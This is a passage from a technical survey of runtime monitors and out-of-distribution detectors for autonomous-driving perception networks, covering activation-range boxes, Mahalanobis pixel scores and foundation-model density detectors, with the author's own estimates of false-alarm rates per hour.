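*From the 2018 experiments of Cheng and colleagues; the last column is own arithmetic.*

At the loosest setting, more than half of the alarms were for images the network had misclassified, although it misclassified only 3.27% of all validation images. But the sample may have been very small. All eight published percentages fit a group of 240 images, of which the loosest monitor flagged 11, including six that the network had misclassified (own arithmetic). The team also used validation images to decide how far to loosen the monitor, which tends to make results look better than they would on new images. A false-alarm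 rate of 2.1% is also high for driving. If every frame contained a stop sign, about 750 frames an hour would trigger false alarms (own arithmetic).

The team's case study was closer to driving. In a motorway pilot system, one component finds vehicles, another finds lanes, and a small network uses both results to choose the vehicle directly ahead or indicate that there is none. The researchers attached their monitor to this small network, which receives lane positions and vehicle outlines instead of pixels. Fresh paint or low sun could therefore affect the network only by changing the first two components' output. The paper describes the design but gives no alarm rates.

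### Ranges and finite training data

On-off patterns ignore how strongly a unit responds. In 2019, two groups independently proposed recording the lowest and highest activation of each unit instead. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network's output never points far to the left when the road bends right. Proofs that had to cover every possible image kept failing on images no camera would produce. The team therefore proved the property only for activations within the ranges recorded on a stretch of the German A9 motorway, and used a monitor to check that activations stayed within those ranges during the drive. An alarm means that the safety proof does not cover the current frame.

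Cheng gives the algorithm in general form. Here f_j(v) is the activation of unit j on frame v, and L_j and U_j are the limits of that activation's range.

1. Start with L_j = +∞ and U_j = −∞ for every monitored unit.
2. For each training frame v, replace L_j with min(L_j, f_j(v)) and U_j with max(U_j, f_j(v)).
3. On the road, warn about a new frame x if f_j(x) < L_j or f_j(x) > U_j for at least one unit.

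*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out that this monitor gives false warnings only while new images of known classes can still widen its ranges, and treats a false warning as a sign of insufficient training data. When the monitor also learned from the test images, the false warnings necessarily disappeared, because its ranges then included the values from those images.

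Probability theory gives an idea of how much data is enough. Suppose the n training frames and one new frame are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 frames is equally likely. For a single unit, the new frame then has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of producing the highest activation of them all, and the same chance of producing the lowest. Its chance of leaving that unit's range is therefore at most 2/(n + 1). Adding up the chances for d monitored units gives

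chance of an alarm ≤ 2d/(n + 1).

With 10,000 training frames and 100 units, the limit is about 2%, or 720 alarm frames an hour (own arithmetic). The true rate is lower when units reach their extremes on the same frames, but it is not zero. If no two frames give a unit exactly the same activation, the chance that this unit alone raises a false alarm on a frame is exactly 2/(n + 1), or about seven alarm frames an hour. This figure is roughly halved for a ReLU unit whose lowest recorded activation is zero, because its activation cannot fall below zero.

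With T hours of exchangeable training frames, the limit is about 2d/T alarm frames an hour at any frame rate, so a monitor with 100 units would need about 200 hours to bring the limit down to one an hour (own arithmetic). Recording more units, or dividing the same data among more classes, raises the limit. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images per class for German traffic signs. For a layer of 84 units, 1,000 images give a limit of about 17% (own arithmetic). They found the data insufficient and enlarged the ranges by 10%.

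The assumption behind the formula does not hold for video. At 10 frames a second, 10,000 frames are less than 17 minutes of driving, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. If each four-second scene counts as one observation, the recording contains only 250 of them. The limit on the chance that a new scene sets off at least one alarm is then about 80%, which is too high to be useful (own arithmetic). Even whole scenes are not exchangeable with new ones if engineers recorded them all on one afternoon and the car drives the next morning. The ranges also come from the frames used to train the network, and its activations on those frames may differ systematically from its activations on new ones. Building the ranges from separate recordings would solve only this last problem.

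### False alarms on the track

Cheng's vehicle used a network that turned camera images into waypoints. The training data were good enough to produce a working network, but the monitor raised too many false alarms. Cheng attributes them to the limited sample of training frames and to random variation in how engineers collected the frames, such as tiny changes in lighting over the day. The paper reports no test that varied only the light, so the share of false alarms caused by lighting is unknown.

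A monitor can raise an alarm over a change that barely affects the network's output, because it fires whenever an activation leaves its training range, however slightly. If a unit's highest activation in training was 0.600 and slightly brighter light raises it to 0.603, the monitor fires just as it would at 6.0, even though such a small change may hardly move the waypoint.

Cheng found that widening the ranges with validation images was not enough to fix the problem. This is plausible if the validation images come from the same recording sessions and contain little of the lighting the car encounters later. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a monitor that extends every range by the same small constant. But some units respond to a change in light far more than others, so a constant that is large enough for one unit can be too small for another.

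### Computing a margin for each unit

Cheng's remedy calculates how far a small disturbance could move each unit's value and widens the unit's range by that much. It repeats this calculation for every training frame.

1. Choose the largest disturbance Δ to allow, and the layer where it enters. This can be the image itself or any layer before the monitored one.
2. Let every value in that layer move up or down by as much as Δ, independently of the others.
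3. Work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer could then take, and continue layer by layer to the monitored one.
4. Use these worst-case values, l_j and u_j, in place of the single activation f_j(v). The lower limit becomes min(L_j, l_j) and the upper limit max(U_j, u_j).

The third step needs only addition and multiplication. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights w₁, w₂, … and adds the results. If each input can change by up to Δ, the sum can change by at most Δ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.25 has an activation of 0.75. With Δ = 0.1, the activation can change by 0.075 either way, so the interval runs from 0.675 to 0.825. If 0.75 was the highest activation in training, the upper limit of the range rises to at least 0.825. All of this is calculated before the car drives, and the monitor makes the same comparisons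 on the road as it did without this step.

An on-off pattern monitor does the equivalent by accepting both states for any unit that the disturbance could switch. Cheng also describes a finer version that sorts each activation into one of four intervals instead of two.

The method guarantees that the monitor will not fire on a new frame if every value, at the layer where the disturbance enters, lies within Δ of the corresponding value in a single training frame. This covers sensor noise and slight dimming, but not glare or fresh paint, which change some pixels by far more than any small Δ.

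The calculated margins are often wider than necessary. Suppose two units always have the same value, between 0.675 and 0.825, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, but the interval method treats the two units as independent and allows anything from −0.15 to 0.15. This extra width can accumulate from layer to layer, and a monitor whose ranges are too wide misses real shifts. More exact methods track how activations vary together, but Cheng used simple intervals.

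### What the track test measured

Widening the ranges cut the best monitor's alarm rate on frames from within the vehicle's design domain from 0.62% to 0.125%. At 10 frames a second, this is a drop from about 223 alarm frames an hour to about 45 (own arithmetic). Cheng also created scenes with dark conditions, a construction site and ice on the track, none of which were in the training data. The original monitor fired on these scenes at a substantially higher rate than on ordinary frames, and widening the ranges left the detection rate roughly the same.

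The drop in false alarms is unsurprising because the new ranges contain the old ones. With the same units and training frames, the widened monitor can never fire on a frame that the original accepts, so it also cannot detect more shifts. The useful finding is that false alarms fell greatly with little loss of detection, but the paper supports this only with the words "roughly the same" and doesn't give the detection rates or the size of Δ.

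Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and gives neither the driving time nor the number of frames. Allowing for rounding, the two rates could come from a test on 800 frames in which false alarms fell from five to one, or equally from a much longer test. A test on 800 frames would cover only 80 seconds of driving, and one alarm in 800 independent frames is compatible with anything from about one to 250 alarm frames an hour (own arithmetic, 95% interval). The 0.62% also comes from the best of several monitors, and a monitor chosen for its test result usually does worse on new data.

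Some of the other monitors had no false positives, but they hardly ever issued warnings. A monitor can easily achieve a low false-alarm rate if its ranges are so wide that no values fall outside them, so the 0.125% rate means little without a detection rate.

The 45 alarm frames an hour could be 45 separate one-frame alarms or a single episode of four and a half seconds. Cheng judged alarms by the design domain, so an alarm inside it counted as false even if the waypoint on that frame was wrong. The rate would probably be higher on a public road than on the track, where the same bends and background return on every lap. Engineers could also retrain on the scenes that caused alarms.

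### Boxes around detected objects

Recording a range for every unit puts the training data in a box with one dimension per unit. The box can also contain many combinations of activations that never occurred together. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found it too coarse for some of their proofs, and in certain cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring units.

Tighter shapes take more computing time. Henzinger and colleagues tested "octagons", which add limits on every pair of units, on handwritten digits. Octagons can detect more novel images than boxes but may also raise more false warnings, and the test took 121 seconds with octagons and two with boxes. Boxes in four layers detected more novel images than octagons in one layer and raised fewer false warnings. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered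 more flexible shapes but kept boxes because they take less computation. A common compromise is to sort the training data into clusters and draw a separate box around each.

*BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) applies this to object detection in road images. Its monitor checks each detected object instead of the whole frame, using 1,024 activations per object. It stores up to several thousand boxes of activation ranges for each class and accepts a detection if the activations fall inside any box of the predicted class. Otherwise, it marks the object as unknown. On one of the two driving datasets, the monitor increased processing time for an image with 1,000 candidate regions from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, which would still allow 10 frames a second.

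With only a few hundred objects in each cluster and 1,024 units, tight boxes would reject a large share of ordinary objects. Wu and colleagues therefore enlarge the boxes until they accept 95% of the objects from the normal data. Their main measure, FPR95, is the share of unknown objects that the monitor then wrongly accepts. For one version of the detector, trained on the KITTI driving dataset, FPR95 was 3.69% on unknown objects from a general photo collection, compared with 15.97% for an earlier method called VOS. When the same version was trained on BDD100K, a more varied driving dataset, FPR95 was 37.77%, compared with 48.93% for VOS.

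The enlargement fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% of detected objects. In traffic with ten detected vehicles, this means one wrongly rejected vehicle every two frames on average, or 18,000 rejections an hour at 10 frames a second. Even if these were grouped into episodes of 40 frames each, there would be 450 episodes an hour (own arithmetic). The consequences depend on what the car does with an unknown object. A system that alerts the driver each time would be unusable, but a planner that keeps treating the object as an obstacle may not need an alarm.

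Comparisons with other kinds of detector are scarce. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors, but its AUROC table omits the box monitor, which has no single threshold. Henzinger and colleagues had already solved this problem by enlarging all boxes by a common factor, which then serves as the threshold. On digits with five known classes, a factor of 0.09 removed every false warning. The false-alarm rate also depends on the goal engineers set for the tuning. As an example, Azeem and colleagues suggest detecting as many blurry images as possible while still accepting at least 70% of normal ones. On the road, that would allow up to 10,800 alarm frames an hour (own arithmetic).

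Some of the errors in published results come from the test data. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found that up to 13% of the objects in widely used collections of "unknown" images belong to known classes, such as cars. When a monitor correctly accepts such a car, the test counts it as a missed unknown object. If the published FPR95 is 30%, 13% of the supposedly unknown objects are really known, and the monitor accepts 95% of those, then it accepts only about 20% of the truly unknown objects (own arithmetic).

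The normal images contain the opposite error. Some include unlabelled animals, such as camels and penguins, which the detector can mistake for a known class. When the monitor correctly flags one of these mistakes, the test counts a false alarm. If 1% of the detections in the normal data were such mistakes and the monitor flagged all of them, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would be about 4% (own arithmetic). Because of these errors, engineers who enlarge the monitor's boxes to reach the 95% target also make them larger than they need to be, which lets more unknown objects through.

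## Four road datasets: one network in other cities and with other cameras

Cheng's vehicle passed the same bends on every lap, but a car on public roads also has to work in cities where engineers recorded no training data. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) tested a detector under such conditions in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They ran three networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images mostly from German cities, on new Cityscapes images and three other datasets without retraining. KITTI-360 comes from Karlsruhe, Audi's A2D2 from south-eastern Germany, and BDD100K from the United States and Israel.

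The networks perform semantic segmentation, assigning a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. One is PSPNet, and the other two are versions of DeepLab built on the standard networks ResNet-101 and MobileNet-v2. The detector also works on individual pixels. When it rejects one, the system discards the network's answer for that pixel and keeps its answers for the rest of the image.

### A distance for every pixel

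A segmentation network outputs 19 values for each pixel, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest value. Henriksson and colleagues apply the Mahalanobis distance to these 19 values in three steps.

1. Run the Cityscapes training images through the network and collect the output values of correctly classified pixels, up to a million per class and at most 10,000 per class from any one image.
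2. For each class c, compute the average output μ_c and the covariance matrix S_c.
3. For a new pixel with predicted class c, compute the Mahalanobis distance between its output values and μ_c, using S_c.

So a pixel labelled "car" gets a high score if its 19 values differ from those of typical, correctly recognised car pixels. Each class has its own covariance matrix here, whereas Lee and colleagues use one for all classes.

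The detector reads only the network's 19 outputs, so a change in lighting that alters the inner layers but not the outputs cannot cause a rejection. This should prevent some of the false alarms that Kamoi and Kobayashi's analysis would predict. But the detector will also miss an error if the network produces typical output values for the wrong class. These results are therefore weak evidence about detectors that read earlier layers.

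### Trading coverage for risk

Rejecting doubtful pixels leaves fewer errors among the rest, but the system then classifies less of the road. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that the system still classifies. Risk is 1 − IoU, where IoU (intersection over union) measures how well the region that the network assigns to a class matches the region that human annotators or labelling software assigned to it. IoU is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them.

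Suppose that 100 pixels belong to the predicted or the labelled region of a car, and 80 belong to both. IoU is 80% and risk is 20%. If the detector rejects 12 of the 100 pixels, eight of them wrong and four right, then 76 of the remaining 88 belong to both regions and risk falls to 13.6%. Random rejection would leave risk at about 20%. If all 12 rejected pixels had been right, risk would rise to 22.7% (own arithmetic).

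Henriksson and colleagues set hypothetical safety requirements of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. They treat a dataset as in-distribution for a network if some threshold satisfies both.

To draw the curves, they gave each image its own 60 thresholds, spaced between the smallest and largest distances in that image, and averaged the results at each of the 60 positions. They acknowledge that this is infeasible online and call it the detector's best case. Finding the position where risk reaches 15% also requires labels, which a moving car does not have.

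The procedure also removes information about the image as a whole. If an unfamiliar camera doubled every distance in an image, the thresholds would double too, and the detector would reject the same pixels. The experiment therefore tests how well the score ranks pixels within an image, not whether a fixed threshold would recognise an unfamiliar city.

### Results on the four datasets

The table gives the results for two of the networks. AUROC here measures how well the distance separates correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones, not how well it separates one dataset from another.

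| Images | PSPNet: IoU | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk | DeepLab (ResNet-101): IoU | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.48% | 0.89 | 99.19% | 80.95% | 0.88 | 98.67% |
| KITTI-360 training | 74.41% | 0.77 | 94.59% | 76.10% | 0.80 | 98.31% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 72.81% | 0.76 | 86.19% | 74.73% | 0.79 | 93.48% |
| A2D2 | 59.38% | 0.64 | 0.27% | 68.77% | 0.69 | 42.66% |
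| BDD100K, USA | 46.86% | 0.63 | 0.08% | 57.45% | 0.73 | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.07% | 0.61 | 0.16% | 57.31% | 0.69 | 0.07% |

*From Henriksson and colleagues. None of the networks had trained on the KITTI-360 images.*

The distance separates correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones best on Cityscapes, where errors are fewest. AUROC is much lower on BDD100K and A2D2, where a working detector would be most useful. On several datasets, PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold became stricter, because the detector removed a larger share of the correctly classified pixels than of the misclassified ones.

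The coverage figures exaggerate some differences. On A2D2, the ResNet-101 network kept 42.66% of pixels at 15% risk, but a limit of 15.24% would have raised this to 50%, because the risk curve is so flat there that a tiny change in the limit changes coverage a lot. On KITTI-360, the MobileNet version had an IoU of 71.66% on the training images and 70.92% on the validation images, yet it passed on the training images with 62.22% coverage and failed on the validation images with 46.36%. Both sets show the same city through the same cameras. PSPNet's coverage of 0.27% on A2D2 does mean that the detector could not make this network's output acceptable, but not that PSPNet is 150 times worse than the ResNet-101 network.

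Some later work fixes coverage and measures the remaining errors. This is closer to an alarm budget than fixing the risk, because it sets the share of rejections. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, keep 90% of the predicted regions in each image and count how many of those overlap with no true region of the same class. On Cityscapes images, one score had a slightly higher AUROC than another (0.8420 against 0.8375) but left slightly more failures (24.71% against 24.46%).

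None of these figures can be converted into alarms per hour. At 99.19% coverage, about 17,000 pixels can be rejected in a Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels (own arithmetic), so an alarm for any rejected pixel would sound on almost every frame. A driver warning would need a second rule, such as a minimum area of rejected road. Estimating alarm episodes would also require tests on continuous video, which Henriksson explains in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023) were ruled out by a lack of suitable public datasets.

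### Which rejections were false alarms?

Henriksson and colleagues count every dataset except Cityscapes as an outlier set, because each comes from a different country or camera, or follows different labelling rules. Under this definition, no rejection on those datasets can be a false alarm. Henriksson objects in the thesis that a network handles many outliers correctly, and Guérin and colleagues make a similar objection.

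PSPNet's IoU fell from 82% on Cityscapes to 47% on the American images of BDD100K, so alarms for whole images would have been justified. But the detector rejected 99.92% of the individual pixels to reach the risk limit, and the network must have classified many of those correctly. More than 47% of pixels can be correct at an IoU of 47%, because each wrong pixel counts against both the class that the network missed and the one that it predicted. If the score pooled all pixels, 47% would correspond to about 64% correct (own arithmetic). The true share was probably higher, because the published score weights all classes equally and rare classes usually do worst. On this estimate, most of the pixel rejections were false alarms.

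KITTI-360 is a closer test of benign change. It was recorded in Karlsruhe, near the cities in Cityscapes, its labelling rules build on those of Cityscapes, and PSPNet's IoU stayed near 73%. The detector still rejected 13.81% of pixels in the validation images at the 15% risk limit. The paper does not report how many of these were correct. If the network had misclassified 10% of all pixels, at least 28% of the rejections would have been false, because even a perfect detector would have had to reject some correct pixels to reach 13.81%. With the reported AUROC of 0.76, and assuming normally distributed scores with equal variance for correct and misclassified pixels, that share would be about 70% (own arithmetic).

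Even an IoU of 73% may not be good enough for safe driving. Nobody used these networks to drive a car in the experiment, so the results cannot show whether any rejection required a response.

Dario and colleagues found a similar conflict with their runway images. Their novelty monitor rejected many images with artificial fog or noise, and could do so even when the landing network performed well. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such images are rare in practice. That argument does not apply to unfamiliar places on the road, because someone who commutes to a city missing from the training data drives there every working day.

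### What changes along with the dataset

When researchers swap one driving dataset for another, several things change together:

- **Camera position and angle.** Some BDD100K images do not look straight ahead, while the cameras in the other datasets do.
- **Image shape.** KITTI-360 images are 3.74 times as wide as they are high, and Cityscapes images are twice as wide.
- **Labelling rules.** A2D2 divides some broad classes into finer ones, for example by separating drivable cobblestones from normal street. Henriksson and colleagues matched class names but did not merge these finer classes, and they suspect that this lowered the scores.
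- **Country and scenery.** Roads, buildings and the mix of vehicles differ between Germany, the United States and Israel.

Datasets can also be labelled differently. *KITTI-360* (Liao, Xie and Geiger, 2021) describes how annotators marked objects in three dimensions and a model then transferred the labels to the images. Some apparent network errors could therefore be errors in the label transfer.

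The camera alone can have a large effect. *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that changes in camera position on the vehicle cut two standard detection scores by up to 54% and 67%. Those networks estimate distances to objects, which depend more directly on camera position than segmentation does. To isolate this effect, *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) simulates the same traffic with two sets of cameras, one mounted 50 cm lower than the other, because no existing dataset contained simultaneous recordings from two types of vehicle. The problem extends to lidar, where *3DLabelProp* (2025) finds a change of sensor between every pair of datasets.

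BDD100K offers a rough check on the role of place, because its American and Israeli images follow the same labelling rules. IoU was lower on the Israeli images than on the American ones by 1.8 points for PSPNet, 5.6 for the MobileNet network and 0.1 for the ResNet-101 network. It fell much further from Cityscapes validation to the American images, by 35.6, 32.5 and 23.5 points respectively (own arithmetic). This suggests that country alone did not cause the collapse, but the evidence is weak because there are only 362 Israeli images and both parts are far from the German training data.

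A dataset swap therefore cannot measure a false-alarm rate for driving. A car keeps its camera, image shape and definition of "road" when it drives into another city, so rejections caused by changes in those things would not occur on the trip. Labels can also distort the count in either direction. If the network calls a cobbled street "road" and the labels use a different class, the test counts a rejection as correct even though the network's answer was adequate for driving.

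Engineers also can't use a dataset swap to tune a threshold for ordinary variation. Suppose a detector scores familiar frames around 10, harmless low sun 20, dangerous glare 30 and images from another camera 100. Thresholds of 15, 25 and 50 all separate the two datasets perfectly. But the detector raises a false alarm on harmless sun at 15 and misses the glare at 50. Only 25 handles both correctly, and the dataset comparison gives engineers no reason to choose it.

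### One safety measure among several

Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that differences in sensors, scenes, objects and image quality make their comparison unfair to networks trained on a single dataset, but they note that the same pattern appeared in all three networks. They recommend repeating the experiment with networks trained on images from several datasets.

They justify the method by its use in safety engineering. An engineer can assign a network a requirement such as "at most 15% risk" and check it, whereas an AUROC has no direct meaning for safety. In Henriksson's example from the Cityscapes training images, PSPNet falls short of a required IoU of 95% without a detector, but reaches it if the system accepts only 62% of pixels. No threshold achieves an IoU of 98%, so the engineers would have to relax the requirement, train the network further or narrow the operational design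 domain.

The team presents the distance as one of many safety measures in a repeated cycle of testing and improvement. They note that rejecting a pixel does not remove the hazard in front of the car, and that the vehicle should proceed with caution when it rejects one. This is a reasonable argument for using the curves during development, but a weaker one for the detector itself, which helped least on the datasets where the networks made the most errors.

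Training on more varied images may also make a network worse at detecting unknown objects. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Generalize or Detect?* that segmentation networks trained to cope with new surroundings often failed to detect unknown objects, while networks trained to detect them became highly uncertain about familiar things that merely looked different, such as cars in other colours or pedestrians in other clothes. They generated training images containing both unknown objects and familiar ones with a changed appearance, and trained the network to be more uncertain about the unknown objects. This improved both segmentation in new surroundings and detection of unknown objects on several road benchmarks. It is one of the few approaches aimed directly at alarms caused by a new car model, but it requires retraining the perception network.

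### Same dataset, different place or season

A fairer test would hold the camera and labels constant and change only the place, season or time of day. Several studies from 2026 come close, though most measure driving performance instead of alarms.

In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for networks that plan a car's path from sensor data, lie within four metres of a training scene. They re-split the data so that training and test areas hardly overlap, retrained the networks and compared the old and new versions on the same 7,941 scenes. The three planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on the new split. A planner with no view of the road scored 1.5 points lower. When they removed Pittsburgh from the original training data, two of the planners lost about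 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities.

A new place can therefore be a harmful shift, even within one dataset. An earlier experiment without Pittsburgh found no performance loss for another planner, but it used partly re-rendered scenes, and Poh and colleagues did not test whether their result holds under re-rendering.

The overlap also matters for false-alarm rates, although Poh and colleagues did not test a detector. Activations from streets in the training data will probably resemble the training activations more closely than activations from new streets would. A false-alarm rate measured on the training streets would then be too low for a car driven elsewhere.

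Results can differ widely between districts of the same unfamiliar city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a driving network only on Boston data and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The average error of its planned path rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01% to 0.10% in one district and 0.51% in another. *CityGen* (2026) proposes the reverse test, training in Singapore and evaluating in Boston, and includes object detection and segmentation as well as planning.

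*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested a steering network in a simulator that builds realistic views from recorded drives, changing one condition at a time. Driving success fell by about 31% when the scene changed from day to night or from countryside to city, and by about 7% in moderate rain. A change of season could have a drastic effect.

The size of the loss also depended on the network. Averaged over the changed conditions, a conventional image network succeeded in 40.4% of runs, while one that used features from a large pretrained vision model succeeded in up to 88.5%. A detector's alarm at nightfall could therefore be correct in one car and false in another on the same road.

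*Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a shift detector on unseen cities, for networks that predict how other road users will move. But it treats the new cities as shifts that the detector should find. An alarm in Tel Aviv, for example, counts as a success even if the prediction was good, so the AUROC is not evidence about false alarms.

Two recordings can also give different alarm rates because they contain different mixtures of scenes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, address this problem in evaluating driving performance. They train a classifier to distinguish scenes in one set of road tests from those in another. If it does better than guessing, they look for the kinds of scene that differ and reweight them to match the target mixture.

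The same correction could apply to false alarms. Suppose a detector fires on 1% of harmless motorway frames and 4% of harmless city frames. On a recording of 80% motorway and 20% city driving, it would fire on 1.6% of harmless frames, or 576 an hour at 10 frames a second. For a fleet that spends half its time in cities, the rate would be 2.5%, or 900 an hour (own arithmetic). The correction works only if the recording contains every kind of scene the fleet meets and the detector's false-alarm rate for each kind is the same in the recording as in the fleet.

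Two existing datasets are suitable for a seasonal test. *Boreas* (2022) consists mainly of repeated drives along one route near the University of Toronto over a year, and *Ithaca365* (2022) repeats its routes in different weather. Engineers could set a detector's threshold on some of the summer drives, then count alarms on the other summer drives and on the winter ones. The other summer drives would give the false-alarm rate without a change of season, and labels on the winter frames would show which of the additional alarms coincided with errors. A single route cannot show how the detector behaves in a new city. Engineers could test that on the *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), which covers 14 European countries but contains few images from most of the continent.

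## Artificial and real weather: detectors built on foundation-model features

Weather is easier to isolate than place, because researchers can add fog to an existing image or photograph the same street on a clear day and a foggy one. Keser and colleagues used both kinds of image in their benchmark. Their best detector caught every image with artificial rain or heavy artificial fog, but missed 35% of the real images labelled "rain". These figures measure missed shifts, so readers have to work out the false-alarm rate from how the researchers set the threshold and chose the images.

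### Features from a separate network

Vision foundation models are large networks trained on varied images so that engineers can reuse their activations, usually called features, for other tasks. Keser and colleagues compared four. CLIP learned to match 400 million images with text, DINO and its successor DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Grounding DINO learned to find objects described in words. A version of Grounding DINO called SwinB, which turns each image into 768 features, gave the best results.

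The detector takes no input from the driving network, so an alarm means only that the image's foundation-model features are unusual. The driving network may still be performing well.

Keser and colleagues chose to judge whole images partly to limit false alarms. In a supplement to an earlier version of the paper, they argue that detectors working on individual pixels have too many chances to be wrong. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so if a detector wrongly flagged one pixel in a million, independently of the others, 88% of harmless frames would contain at least one flagged pixel (own arithmetic).

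SwinB processed about 16 full-size images a second on a data-centre graphics card, which is fast enough to keep up with 10 frames a second. The team suggests checking only every nth frame to save computation. This would also reduce the number of alarm frames but would not shorten a long alarm episode.

### Gaussian mixtures and normalising flows

The benchmark compares five ways of describing the training features. The simplest averages the similarity between a new image's features and those of each training image. The two density models, Gaussian mixtures and normalising flows, performed best in the weather tests.

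Each of the K bell-shaped clouds in a Gaussian mixture has a centre μ_k, a covariance matrix Σ_k and a weight π_k, and the density at features f is

p(f) = π₁N(f; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(f; μ_K, Σ_K).

The model finds clusters of image features without labels. One cluster might cover narrow streets and another wide avenues. The novelty score is −log p(f), so an image whose features are far from every cluster scores high.

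Even a single cloud needs a lot of data. With 768 features, its centre and covariance matrix contain about 296,000 numbers to estimate, and Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images. The cloud therefore fits the training images more closely than new ones. If the features followed one bell-shaped distribution, a threshold that flagged 5% of the training images would flag more than 99% of new images from the same distribution (own arithmetic). To avoid this, engineers have to set the threshold on images that were not used to fit the cloud.

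A normalising flow handles more complicated shapes. With g as its reversible map to a standard bell-shaped distribution, the density of a new image is

log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J(f)|.

The last term, in which J is the matrix of g's derivatives, corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. Keser and colleagues used a design called Real-NVP, which splits the features into two groups at each step. It leaves the first group x₁ unchanged and uses it to rescale and shift the second:

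y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁).

Small neural networks learn the functions s and t.

Suppose there are only two features, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always within about 0.1 of x₁² in the training images. A suitable step is y₂ = 10(x₂ − x₁²). A frame with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4.1 gives y₂ = 1, which is ordinary. A frame with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 gives y₂ = −30, which is practically impossible under a standard bell curve, although each feature value is common on its own. The same sensitivity can cause false alarms. If a harmless change in light raises x₂ by 0.5 without changing x₁, y₂ rises by five standard deviations.

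### Which weather the detectors caught

Here, FPR95 is the share of shifted images that the detector misses at a 5% false-alarm rate, so 100% minus FPR95 is the share that would raise an alarm.

| Images | Grounding DINO with flow | Grounding DINO with mixture | DINOv2 with average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Artificial fog, light | 64% | 21% | 11% |
| Artificial fog, heavy | 100% | 83% | 24% |
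| Artificial lens flare | 95% | 74% | 17% |
| Artificial rain | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Real fog | 92% | 84% | 18% |
| Real night | 98% | 90% | 65% |
| Real "rain" | 65% | 40% | 23% |
| Real snow | 96% | 76% | 34% |
| Real objects on the road | 84% | 68% | 70% |
| Artificial objects added to images | 98% | 42% | 27% |

*Share of images flagged, calculated from the FPR95 values of Keser and colleagues. Grounding DINO is the SwinB version and DINOv2 the largest version.*

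The flow's performance seems to depend more on how strongly the weather changes the image than on whether the weather is real. The flow caught nearly all the real night and snow images, but it was no better on light artificial fog than on real "rain".

The two rain tests also depict different conditions. The artificial images have drops on the camera lens, while the real ones, according to the supplement, show wet streets after the rain has stopped. A wet street changes reflections and colours but leaves most of the view clear, so the detector's weaker reaction to the real images is unsurprising.

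Keser and colleagues suggest that the models are more sensitive to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. The rain results fit this explanation, but the results for CLIP's largest convolutional version do not. Paired with a flow, that version missed 67% of the images with light artificial fog and 47% with artificial flare, but only 4% with real fog and 3% with real snow.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the artificial and real tests use different reference images and thresholds, so the weather alone may not explain the gap between their results. For artificial weather, the researchers fitted the density models to Cityscapes. For real weather, they used clear-weather images from ACDC, a collection of 4,006 images of bad driving conditions, each paired with a clear-weather image from the same location. Within the real-weather test, this pairing avoids many of the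 problems of swapping datasets.

Artificial images can also carry traces of how they were made. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) fitted a Real-NVP flow to image-quality measurements from the BDD100K driving dataset. The flow reacted to images from the CARLA driving simulator, which the paper attributes to fundamental differences between simulated and real images. The test used only 100 images from each dataset. A similar effect might partly explain the flow's success with the added objects in Keser's benchmark, since an image generator painted them into existing photographs.

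### The false alarms behind a good score

Even a detector with an FPR95 of 0 flags 5% of normal images, or 1,800 alarm frames an hour (own arithmetic). The researchers choose this 5% by setting the threshold on the same normal images they use to report the result. Cityscapes has 500 validation images, so the threshold depends on about 25 of them. On new images from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate could be about 3% to 7%, or roughly 1,200 to 2,600 alarm frames an hour (own arithmetic, 95% interval).

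A stricter threshold might be possible when the shift is obvious. If every image with heavy artificial fog scored higher than every normal image, engineers could raise the threshold until none of the 500 normal images caused an alarm. But zero alarms in 500 images is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, or some 215 alarm frames an hour (own arithmetic). The benchmark is too small to show that a detector could stay within an alarm budget of a few episodes an hour.

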